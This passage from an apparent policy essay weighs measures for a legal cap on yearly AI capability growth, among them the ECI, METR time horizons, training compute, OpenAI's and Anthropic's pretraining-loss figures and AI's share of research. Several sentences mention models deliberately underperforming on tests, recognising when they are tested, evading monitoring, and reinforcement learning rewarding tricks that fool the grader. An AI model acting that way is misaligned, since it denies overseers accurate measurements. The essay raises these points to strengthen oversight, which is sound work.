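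Time horizons raise the problem in a more dramatic form. METR's fitted curve is nearly the same equation as the ECI's, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of C and the logarithm of the task's length in place of D. The horizon is therefore roughly an exponential transform of a score much like the ECI. Here is the same steady progress in both units, starting from a two-hour horizon and using the conversion above:

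| Year | Capability index | Time horizon | Hours gained in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 2 hours | |
| 1 | 160 | 9 hours | 7 |
| 2 | 170 | 44 hours | 35 |
| 3 | 180 | 209 hours | 165 |

This is a straight line on a chart of the index, but on a chart of hours it rises ever more steeply. Lewis points out that if hours are the true unit, the update from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, which had one of 719, was a larger advance than everything from the invention of computers up to Opus 4.5. Few people believe it was that large, and measured in doublings it was worth about 1.3.

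The exponential trend may reflect how long people take on harder tasks as much as it reflects progress in AI. If each step up in difficulty multiplies the time a person needs, then any person or machine that improves steadily will complete tasks whose lengths grow exponentially. Lewis also notes that METR's engineers were about ten times faster than hired testers on tasks taken from METR's code, which suggests that a task's length depends on who does it.

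Counting in doublings helps, but some doublings are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

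The unit chosen for a growth limit determines how strict a constant cap becomes over time. A cap of 10 points a year allows 7 more hours of work in the first year of the table and 165 in the third. That cap is equally strict every year if danger rises in line with the index, but if danger rises in line with hours of work, it gets looser every year and the authority would have to keep lowering it. Which is right depends on what people can do with a model at each level, so better statistics won't settle the question.

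### Can a rule work without a true unit?

The ranking of models is much more reliable than the distances between them. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler scale to a separate collection of test results and ranked 74 models in much the same order as the ECI, with a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would mean the same order exactly). A legislature could therefore have the authority convert the year's allowance each January into a ceiling, expressed as scores on named benchmarks. For instance, if the best model scores 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model 10 ECI points better should score about 60%. Judging whether a new model is above or below the ceiling requires only a ranking. Uncertainty about the ECI unit still affects where the authority sets the ceiling, but the authority can debate that decision in public before anyone has a model to defend.

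A second reply is that a rule needs a stable convention more than a true unit. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the ECI with another index that uses different benchmarks. The two had a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions, and their estimates of yearly growth at the frontier differed by about 7%. Both depend on benchmarks and may miss the same capabilities, but a company could not easily escape a limit by arguing for the other index.

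Estimates of how fast time horizons grow also seem more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks. The horizons changed by a factor of up to 2.3, but their doubling time changed by less than 10%. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every human time by the same amount doesn't affect the growth rate. An error that gets larger for longer tasks would affect it. Such an error could arise if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, and METR has not published the data needed to rule this out.

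Inflation indexes are conventions too. A statistics office decides which goods go into the basket, how much weight each gets, and how to treat a phone that costs the same as last year's but has a better camera. There is no true rate of inflation independent of these choices, yet central banks have used these indexes to set policy for decades.

The comparison with a price index is fair up to a point. A price index is based on money people spend, so households notice from their bills if it drifts too far from experience. The ECI lacks this check because nobody spends or earns ECI points. Benchmarks also go out of date much faster than bread and rent do, and the scale can change, as when Epoch's rescaling took GPT-5 from 2.65 to 150. A law that set a limit of 10 points would have to name the version of the index, its anchor models, its benchmarks and the test conditions, including the software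 tools and computing power a model may use on each question. If these are fixed for the year, a convention is probably good enough for a limit meant to last a year or two. I would be much less confident over ten years, since by then every original benchmark would be useless.

### When models outgrow the tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. On the logistic curve, going from 98% to 99% counts for as much as going from 50% to 67%, so a few lucky answers or mistakes in the answer key can greatly change a model's estimated capability. When every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, its difficulty is hard to estimate, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones. Benchmarks are most informative when scores fall between these extremes, but models often pass through that range within months.

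An authority would therefore have to replace benchmarks regularly. It would link the old and new tests as W was linked to X, by running both on the same models for a while and using the overlap to put them on one scale. Replacement can still change whether measured growth exceeds the cap. Suppose the best score rises from 150 to 158 on the old set of tests, but on the new set last year's best model scores 151 and this year's scores 162. Growth is 8 points on the old set and 11 on the new one, so a cap of 10 is broken only on the new set. The simplest remedy is to decide before the year begins which set will count, and to use the new one only from the following January.

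Saturation does more damage to a growth limit than to ordinary research. A model that passes nearly every task has shown the least it can do, whereas enforcing a cap requires an estimate of the most it can do. (A model that deliberately underperforms makes this harder still.)

METR ran into this problem in 2026. Its original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Calibrating 50 new 32-hour tasks by timing two people on each would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, and models would keep improving in the meantime.

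In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving exponentially on some tasks whose answers a computer can check, but did worse on tasks that required judgment, such as scoring philosophical arguments.

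For the strongest models, evaluators now rely on other evidence. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. METR based this judgment mainly on one AI research task, along with Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. Such a judgment can inform a decision about risk, but nobody could tell whether "a substantial step" exceeds a cap of 10 points.

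The ECI still produces scores for the newest models, and it is now used for unreleased ones too. In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR charted the company's progress on a version of the index. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed pairs of models on that chart that were 1.6 to 1.7 points apart and appeared to be versions of the same underlying model. If so, further work on a single model could use up about a sixth of a 10-point annual limit, so a law would have to specify which version counts.

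A model can also score high on the index and still fall short at practical work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models, which top the ECI, and four others on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Models could therefore make large and important gains in ordinary work after their benchmark scores can rise no further, and a limit based on the index might miss those gains.

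### Separate limits for separate skills

A general index can also hide a jump in one dangerous skill. If an index averages five skills, and a new model gains 30 points in hacking and none in the other four, the average rises by 6 points, well within a cap of 10.

Real models specialise. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Epoch researchers had earlier found that two numbers explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. One measures general capability, and the other, which its discoverer called "Claudiness", measures strength in coding combined with weakness in vision and math.

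The same statistical method can produce narrower indexes from a chosen group of benchmarks. *Messier* did this for programming and mathematics, and its rankings agreed with Epoch's about as well as they had for general capability. A legislature could cap general capability and add tighter caps on hacking, biology and AI research, and whichever cap a system reached first would limit the whole system. The main obstacle is data, because the method needs many models scored on several of the same tests, and a narrow field has fewer tests.

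Time horizons vary by field as well. METR's original tasks all involved software or research, so METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed greatly in length. A law that referred to "the time horizon" without specifying a field would in effect regulate software skills.

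AI research deserves its own measure because it can speed up everything else. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned each person Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

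This kind of trial avoids much of the trouble with units because an hour saved means the same thing for every model. A cap might allow researchers using the newest model to work at most 1.5 times as fast as researchers using last year's best model on the same task. But the pilot covered only one task, and a program can be made faster only until no improvements remain, so even this measure would eventually need new tasks. Each trial also takes skilled people a working day, which limits how often an authority could repeat it.

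## Measuring growth by training inputs, pretraining loss or AI's share of research

Evaluators can score a model's capability only after a company has built it, and they keep running out of tests that are hard enough. An authority could instead measure the computing power used in training, the model's prediction errors at the end of pretraining, or the share of research that AI now does. These figures can serve as early warnings, but none of them closely tracks what the finished system can do.

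### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while training a model. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023), published in the same month as the 2023 pause letter, proposed limiting its growth. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so the target would let the largest training run in the world grow by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.58, each year. The trend at the time was 0.5 OOMs a year, which is more than a tripling. Nardo took the idea from the 2°C climate target, which gave governments a number to agree on before they had agreed on policies.

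The proposal used the rate to set a ceiling for each year, starting at 10²⁴ operations in 2022 and rising to 6.3 × 10²⁴ in 2026. GPT-4, which took an estimated 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, would not have been allowed until March 2029. Nardo fixed the start at 1 January 2022 because, if the count began on the day of an agreement, anyone who wanted a looser ceiling would gain by prolonging the talks.

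A limit on raw operations only partly restrains growth, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, so a developer needs only about a sixth as many operations to match the previous year's result. Effective compute, which adjusts training computation for these gains, would therefore grow about 9.5-fold a year (1.58 × 6) even if everyone obeyed the limit, compared with about 19-fold without it. After three years under the limit, the largest run would use about four times as many operations and about 860 times as much effective compute.

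Nardo anticipated the problem and suggested multiplying a model's operations by r whenever a major innovation cuts the operations needed for a given test score by a factor of r. This counts such efficiency gains towards the limit but makes the limit far stricter than it looks. With efficiency rising sixfold a year, the largest training run would have to shrink by about three-quarters every year to keep effective growth at 58%. The authority would also need to estimate r by comparing the test scores of models trained in the old and new ways, which brings back all the difficulties of measuring capability.

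Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a law that applied only above that threshold would not have covered them. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

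Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require chips. Limiting compute may therefore be a good way to control growth, even though compute is a poor measure of it.

### How to calculate pretraining loss

Pretraining loss reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how it is calculated. Engineers take text that the model has not seen and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The engineers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, then average the results.

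Suppose the unseen text has two tokens, and a model gives the right token a probability of 50% the first time and 25% the second. The two losses are −ln 0.5 = 0.69 and −ln 0.25 = 1.39, so the average loss is 1.04. A better model that gave the right tokens 60% and 40% would have an average loss of 0.71. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, which is why researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. The weaker model's perplexity is about 2.8, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

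### OpenAI's figures and its proposal for common limits

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI made the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026). He argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a predictor on a very large body of text, and that most other techniques only harness that intelligence. Benchmarks become less useful as models master them, whereas OpenAI has used perplexity for years. He also published OpenAI's own figures, although they give competitors a clearer view of its progress.

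OpenAI measured the models on a collection of its internal source code. The values and milestones below come from *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026). The third column converts each loss into the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What came with it, according to Pachocki |
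|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | below 0.80 | above 45% | Large advances in cybersecurity and math |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open math problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | Unknown "transformative capabilities" |

Pachocki doesn't know what capabilities models in the 0.68–0.70 window will have, and suspects that nobody is testing for them yet. He sees this as urgent because, soon after OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open math problems appeared one after another in a single internal chat thread. He thinks something similar could happen to AI research, possibly from 2027. He also expects models in the window to be harder to audit and better at recognising when someone is testing them.

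His common limits would therefore rest on perplexity and other measurements. Developers could cross the first limit once they reached a milestone, and his example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Another limit would follow, with its own milestone.

This plan combines a series of fixed ceilings with safety gates, but doesn't limit the speed of progress between ceilings. An annual growth limit could use the same measure by capping how far the loss may fall in a year. With a cap of 0.05, for instance, the loss would take about 17 months to fall from 0.76 to the middle of the window.

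Pachocki's window has weak support. In Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The table's last column lists what people noticed afterwards, so it cannot show that 0.69 is more dangerous than 0.72. A legislature would therefore have no good basis for setting the limit at one loss rather than another, though Pachocki may still be right that something important will happen as the loss falls.

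Nobody knows how low the loss can go, either, as Pachocki points out. Some of any text is impossible to predict, so the floor must be above zero. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the error that any model could remove. If the floor were 0.30, the same fall would remove about a sixth. A constant yearly allowance would therefore permit much bigger improvements as the loss approached the floor, and the authority couldn't tell how close it was.

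### A sudden acceleration, or a quirk of the data?

OpenAI released figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham for METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to them, leaving out an unreleased internal model. On these fits, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the earlier pace and between five and six months at the recent one.

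A cap of 0.05 a year would have allowed everything OpenAI did in the slow period, and the company would then have exceeded it threefold. But AI progress had sped up well before 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration in its capability index (the ECI) to April 2024, when growth at the frontier almost doubled. OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, as Mowshowitz notes, because most of the company's progress in that period came from reinforcement learning and reasoning models. A limit on loss would therefore have given no warning during one of the fastest periods of improvement on record.

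The curve's shape may also be partly an artefact of the measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. One possible cause is that newer models train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve but concedes that it might, since OpenAI admits that its test set is small. A straight line fitted to the few models released since February 2026 is also less certain than one fitted to three years of releases. The acceleration is probably real, because OpenAI's recent models are so much better at other things, but the factor of seven is too uncertain to put into a law.

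### Anthropic's counterexamples

Kaplan answered OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He praised loss as a research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, reports that he had three objections to basing a limit on it. First, loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. Second, developers can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. Third, if a law set a limit on loss, companies would put more of their effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

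Kaplan's evidence on reinforcement learning is striking. The next table lists the loss of several models, their scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI (as given by oaoage), and their public scores from Epoch AI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.1 |
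| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, loss fell by 0.002 while capability rose by about 20 points, twice a 10-point annual allowance. Epoch's error ranges for the two models are 118 to 131 and 144 to 149, so uncertainty in the scores can't explain the rise. A limit on loss would work even worse for GPT-4.5, which predicted text better than o3 but scored about 10 points lower. A minimum loss of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and permitted the more capable o3.

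The agreement between the two indexes adds less support than it seems to because they share data. According to the profile *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, but most of the models come from Epoch's public data. Still, Epoch's scores alone are enough to support Kaplan's point.

Pachocki had conceded that step-by-step reasoning raises capability dramatically without lowering perplexity, but it remained unclear how much progress a cap on loss would allow. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated this using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each model's loss after pretraining and fitted a formula that predicts the finished model's ECI score from that loss and the model's release date. The date term shows how much better models get when the loss stays the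 same.

With pretraining loss held constant, capability still rose by an estimated 6.9 ECI points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the frontier of open-weight models as a whole. So even if companies stopped reducing loss altogether, progress would continue at about half the pace (between 35% and 75%, allowing for statistical error). That would be a large effect for such a simple rule. But under a 10-point annual cap, improvements that loss does not measure would use up about two-thirds of the allowance.

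Ivanov is cautious about applying this result to the leading companies, whose gains could be smaller or larger. Makers of open-weight models can learn from the answers of stronger closed models. A company at the frontier can't, so its gains at a fixed loss might be smaller. But the open-weight developers in the data were free to improve pretraining. A company that could no longer do so would move its best people and its chips to reinforcement learning, and might well gain more than 6.9 points.

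That shift is also why Kaplan worries about danger. Reinforcement learning can reward tricks that fool the grader, a problem pretraining avoids because it doesn't use one. A limit on pretraining loss might slow overall progress while encouraging developers to rely more on the stage of training more likely to produce deceptive behaviour. How serious this is depends on how well developers can grade their models, which remains unsettled.

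### Why two companies' losses are hard to compare

Companies split text into tokens in different ways. GPT-3 used a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4 one of about 100,000, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Loss is an average per token, so a company that splits text into more tokens gets a lower loss without predicting the text any better.

Suppose two companies' models predict the same 600-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If Company A divides the passage into 130 tokens and Company B divides it into 170, A reports a loss of 0.92 per token and B reports 0.71. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Anthropic's models would therefore look much closer to any fixed limit on loss per token than they are.

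Comparing only the yearly change doesn't solve this. If both models improve so that the total loss falls by a tenth, Company A reports a drop of 0.09 and Company B a drop of 0.07. A cap of 0.08 would punish only Company A, though both made the same progress. OpenAI changed how it splits text when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that its published series may not correct for the change.

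This part of the problem is easy to fix by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Both companies in the example would then report 0.2. Ivanov made this kind of correction to compare models from different developers.

The choice of test text is a bigger problem. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code. A model trained on a company's code, or on other work by the same programmers, will predict that company's conventions more easily, and some code is easier to predict because it is more repetitive. Neither company is likely to give its private code to a rival. If they used a public text instead, it could end up in the training data, and a model that had memorised it would score well without being more capable.

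An authority could avoid this problem by collecting its own text and keeping it secret. Ivanov's work suggests that the choice of text may not matter much. It used web pages, code and miscellaneous writing, all more recent than any of the models' training data, and the main result was the same for every mix. But to test closed models, testers would need access to the version of each model produced by pretraining, which companies don't normally give outsiders. They would also have to keep collecting new text, which might become easier for AI to predict as AI writes more of what people publish.

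### How much of the research does AI do?

A third approach is to monitor the process that might accelerate growth. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic released a snapshot of its own figures and plans to let embedded evaluators from several organisations monitor them.

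*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the change Anthropic is watching for as a shift from AI that "collaborates" to AI that "leads". An AI system collaborates when it writes code for an experiment and leads when it decides the direction of the research. This shift matters for safety even if it does not immediately speed up AI development, because people may lose track of why their newest model works as it does.

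But AI's share of research is an ambiguous measure of growth. Suppose AI takes over half of a research team's work and does it almost instantly. If the people can spend all their time on the other half, the team works about twice as fast. If checking the AI's work takes as long as doing it used to, the team works no faster. AI's share is 50% in both cases. A company could also make rapid progress through human ideas alone, and the share would not reflect it.

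An authority would ideally know how much AI speeds up research, but companies have mostly estimated this by asking their staff. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on such a survey. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people judge such questions badly. The report had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that the report had not used, including METR's own tests. METR also criticised the report for considering full automation of research but overlooking the possibility, directly relevant to a growth limit, that AI could greatly accelerate research well before that.

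Counting what researchers produce avoids relying on their opinions, but output can rise for reasons other than faster research. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to infer the speed-up in research from the amount of code a company writes, although some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, they could complete only twice as many projects and so write only twice as much code. If the amount of code more than doubles, either AI has sped up the other work too, or researchers are writing code they would not have bothered with before. Only the former means a larger speed-up in research, and the two cannot be told apart from the amount of code alone.

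The most thorough attempt so far gave outsiders access to a company's internal evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the basis for Cotra's view that Anthropic has already passed its threshold of doubled progress. METR freely published its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together. People with full access to the company's data could therefore still disagree about how much its research had sped up.

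Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable motive when the aim is to slow the field down. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see from this how much they are missing, but they cannot check the conclusion, so a limit that relied on such an assessment would require the public and rival companies to trust the assessor.

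Companies' views of what is too sensitive to publish can change quickly. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, suspected without inside knowledge that the unredacted version contained Anthropic's perplexity scores. Anthropic released its loss curve within a month of METR's publication, after OpenAI had released its own. An authority that could require every company to make the same disclosure at once would remove some of the competitive reason for secrecy.

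### Choosing a measure to bind and others to watch

Kaplan wants to track several indicators together. According to oaoage, they cover overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI accelerates AI research, and Anthropic intends to share data on them with OpenAI and others. Using several indicators is sensible for understanding what is happening, but if a legal limit relies on several and they disagree, a company will point to the one that shows it complied.

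A cap on pretraining loss would have a weakness similar to that of money supply targets. In the 1970s and 1980s, several central banks tried to control inflation by limiting growth in the money supply, which they could measure quickly and which had tended to move with prices. Banks and their customers then changed how they held money, the relationship became unreliable, and the central banks gave up the targets. The link between pretraining loss and capability already broke once, when reasoning models arrived, and a cap would give companies a strong reason to break it again.

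Despite its faults, a capability index run by outside evaluators is the best of the candidate measures for a binding limit lasting a year or two, because it covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Pretraining loss is more useful as an early warning. After a sharp fall, such as OpenAI's in 2026, the authority would know to prepare for a much stronger model before the company had finished training it. Evidence that AI is speeding up research could justify a smaller allowance the following year. Compute is easier to verify than any of these, as Anthropic emphasises, so it is worth recording even where it is a poor measure of growth.

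| Measure | Coverage | Comparability between companies | Timeliness | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Size of training runs, but not better algorithms | Good, if everyone counts the same operations | Before and during training | Fairly low, since large clusters are hard to hide |
| Effective compute | Training runs and better algorithms | Poor, because it depends on efficiency estimates | Only after tests of each new method | High, because companies know their own algorithms best |
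| Pretraining loss | Pretraining only | Poor now, but good with shared secret text and a correction for tokens | Before reinforcement learning begins | Fairly high, through training choices and test format |
| Capability index | All stages of training, for the skills tested | Good, if one evaluator runs the same tests | After training, and less reliable as models outgrow the tests | Moderate, through training for the tests or deliberate underperformance |
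| Time horizon | All stages of training, mostly for software work | Good, if the tasks and tools are the same | After training, and slow to extend to longer tasks | Moderate, for the same reasons |
| AI's share of research | One cause of future growth | Poor, because companies define and record tasks differently | Continuous | High, because the company keeps the records |
| Speed-up in controlled trials | The effect of AI on a few research tasks | Good, if the tasks and participants are similar | After training, with at least a working day per participant | Moderate, through training for the chosen tasks |
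| Outside assessment of research acceleration | Most evidence inside the company | Poor, because it rests on judgment | Months for each assessment | Moderate, because the company influences what evaluators see and publish |

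## Setting the number and the path from year to year

After choosing a measure, a legislature must decide how much growth to allow. It could base the limit on a fraction of past growth, on an estimate of how quickly defences can improve, or on how long it wants before AI reaches a stated capability. Most of the examples here use the ECI because Epoch's dated scores can be used to test a rule on past data.

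### A fraction of past growth

The easiest method is to look up how fast the frontier has been moving and allow a fraction of that, such as half. Nardo's 2023 proposal did this, allowing 40% of the trend in training compute. The difficulty is choosing which period to measure. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and by 14 points a year among the reasoning models that began with OpenAI's o1 series in September 2024. Half of past growth is therefore either 3 or 7 points a year. dprkay puts the trend at 29 points a year on METR's chart of Anthropic's in-house index, which includes unreleased models. Half of that is 14.5 points, more than the public frontier's full recent growth of 14.

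Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the evidence for acceleration by fitting eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, to four measures of capability. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. For the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of math benchmarks, a pair of straight lines predicted best, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as the other. On the fourth measure, a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools, progress had not sped up. Several accelerating curves also predicted well, so it is unclear whether the base rate is a steady 14 points or is still rising.

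Extrapolating from past growth can mislead even over a few months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that in January 2026, the trend since 2019 implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours instead, in case the faster recent trend continued. By early March, METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous record holder, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too low.

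Setting the limit as a fraction of past growth has the advantage that the data already exist. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a simple model in which halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of time horizons, which implies a way to meet such a limit. But a limit set this way isn't based on danger, so if the past pace was reckless, half of it may still be reckless.

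### How fast defences can improve

Leicht wants defenders to have time to repair their software before openly available models catch up with the best attackers. If openly available models trail the frontier by G points and the frontier grows by g points a year, attackers get each new capability G/g years after the leading companies do. If defenders need T years for repairs, g can be at most G/T.

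Epoch's scores give a rough value for G. In November 2025 the best model anyone could download, Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 4 to 5 points behind the frontier, depending on the edition of the index. At 14 points a year, that gap lasts about four months. If defenders need six months, the limit should be 8 to 10 points a year.

I made up the six-month figure, however, because nobody has measured how long these repairs take across the economy. The formula also assumes the gap stays the same. If the makers of downloadable models face no limit, they will close the gap, and slowing the frontier will give defenders much less time than the formula implies.

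Other safeguards develop at their own speeds, and the slowest sets the limit. Anthropic's old policy implied defences that the company could not build in time without drastic measures, which suggests that the safe rate of capability growth is close to zero for some of them. An authority could start recording now how long evaluators, security teams and outside defenders take to finish their work on each new model. Until it has such records, a number based on safeguards will mostly reflect the opinions of whoever chooses it.

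### Working backwards from a delay

The AI Futures Project takes pacing to mean moderating when developers build AIs above a specified capability level. If that level is D points away, growth without a limit would be u points a year, and the legislature wants T extra years, the limit is

g = D/(D/u + T)

With D = 30, u = 14 and T = 1, the wait without a limit would be 2.1 years. A limit of 9.5 points a year would extend it to 3.1 years.

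| Distance to the stated capability | Limit that adds one year, if growth would be 14 | Limit that adds one year, if growth would be 29 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 8.2 | 11.8 |
| 30 points | 9.5 | 14.7 |
| 40 points | 10.4 | 16.8 |

In the last column, the limit gets looser the faster AI would otherwise advance, because the extra year is added to a shorter wait. A legislature would do better to choose the total time rather than the extra year. If it wants at least three years before AI reaches a capability 30 points away, the limit is 10 points a year, however fast AI would otherwise have advanced.

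We lack evidence for D. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guessed that existing trends would lead to something like artificial general intelligence and an intelligence explosion in three to four years, or in one to two if progress accelerated. At 14 points a year, three to four years is 42 to 56 points. But no one has shown that any particular ECI score marks the point where AI can automate its own development, and that point could easily be 20 points away or 60.

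A limit of about 10 points is compatible with all three methods, but so is 7, and so perhaps is 13.

### Where the 2% inflation target came from

Central banks' best-known number, the 2% inflation target, originated in New Zealand. The country had suffered high inflation for most of the previous 15 years when its finance minister, Roger Douglas, said in a television interview in April 1988 that he wanted to cut it to about 0 to 1%. Officials added roughly a point because the price index tended to overstate inflation. In March 1990 the government and the Reserve Bank signed an agreement to bring inflation to between 0 and 2%. Don Brash, the bank's governor, later recalled that the figure had started as almost a chance remark.

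New Zealand's inflation was below 2% by the end of 1991, although unemployment had risen above 10%. Other central banks adopted similar targets during the 1990s, and the US Federal Reserve formally adopted one of 2% in 2012. New Zealand widened its target range to 0–3% in 1996 and changed it to 1–3% in 2002, without losing control of inflation.

A rough inflation target could work because having a target mattered more than its exact level. Steady inflation of 1% or 3% does little more harm than 2%, but uncertainty about the central bank's intentions makes wage bargaining and lending harder. A limit on AI capability growth would bring some of the same benefit, since companies, investors and defenders could plan around a known figure.

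The comparison with New Zealand is weaker in two respects. If a dangerous capability lies 30 points away, an annual limit of 15 points instead of 10 brings it forward by a year, so an error in the number could matter a great deal. New Zealand also had decades to adjust its range, while a growth limit may have only two or three years to work. Both are reasons to start with a low limit. A third reason is that saturated benchmarks tend to understate gains. New Zealand's officials raised their range to allow for a known bias in the index, and the same reasoning would lower a limit on AI.

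### Limiting each year's growth or following a path

Suppose the limit is 10 points a year, the best system starts at 160, and year one ends at 176. A rule that limits each year's growth takes 176 as its new base and allows 186 by the end of year two. A path rule fixes the levels at the outset (170, 180, 190), so it still allows only 180, which leaves at most 4 points of growth for year two.

| | End of year one | Allowed by end of year two | Growth allowed in year two |
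|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rule | 176 | 186 | 10 |
| Path rule | 176 | 180 | 4 |
| Path rule that recovers half the excess each year | 176 | 183 | 7 |

Economists know this as the choice between inflation targeting and price-level targeting. A central bank that targets inflation does not correct its past misses, so they can accumulate, while one that targets the price level has to reverse them. Economists generally expected these reversals to make inflation more variable from year to year. In *Price-Level Targeting versus Inflation Targeting*, Svensson (1999) showed that price-level targeting can instead make inflation less variable when a bank decides afresh each year.

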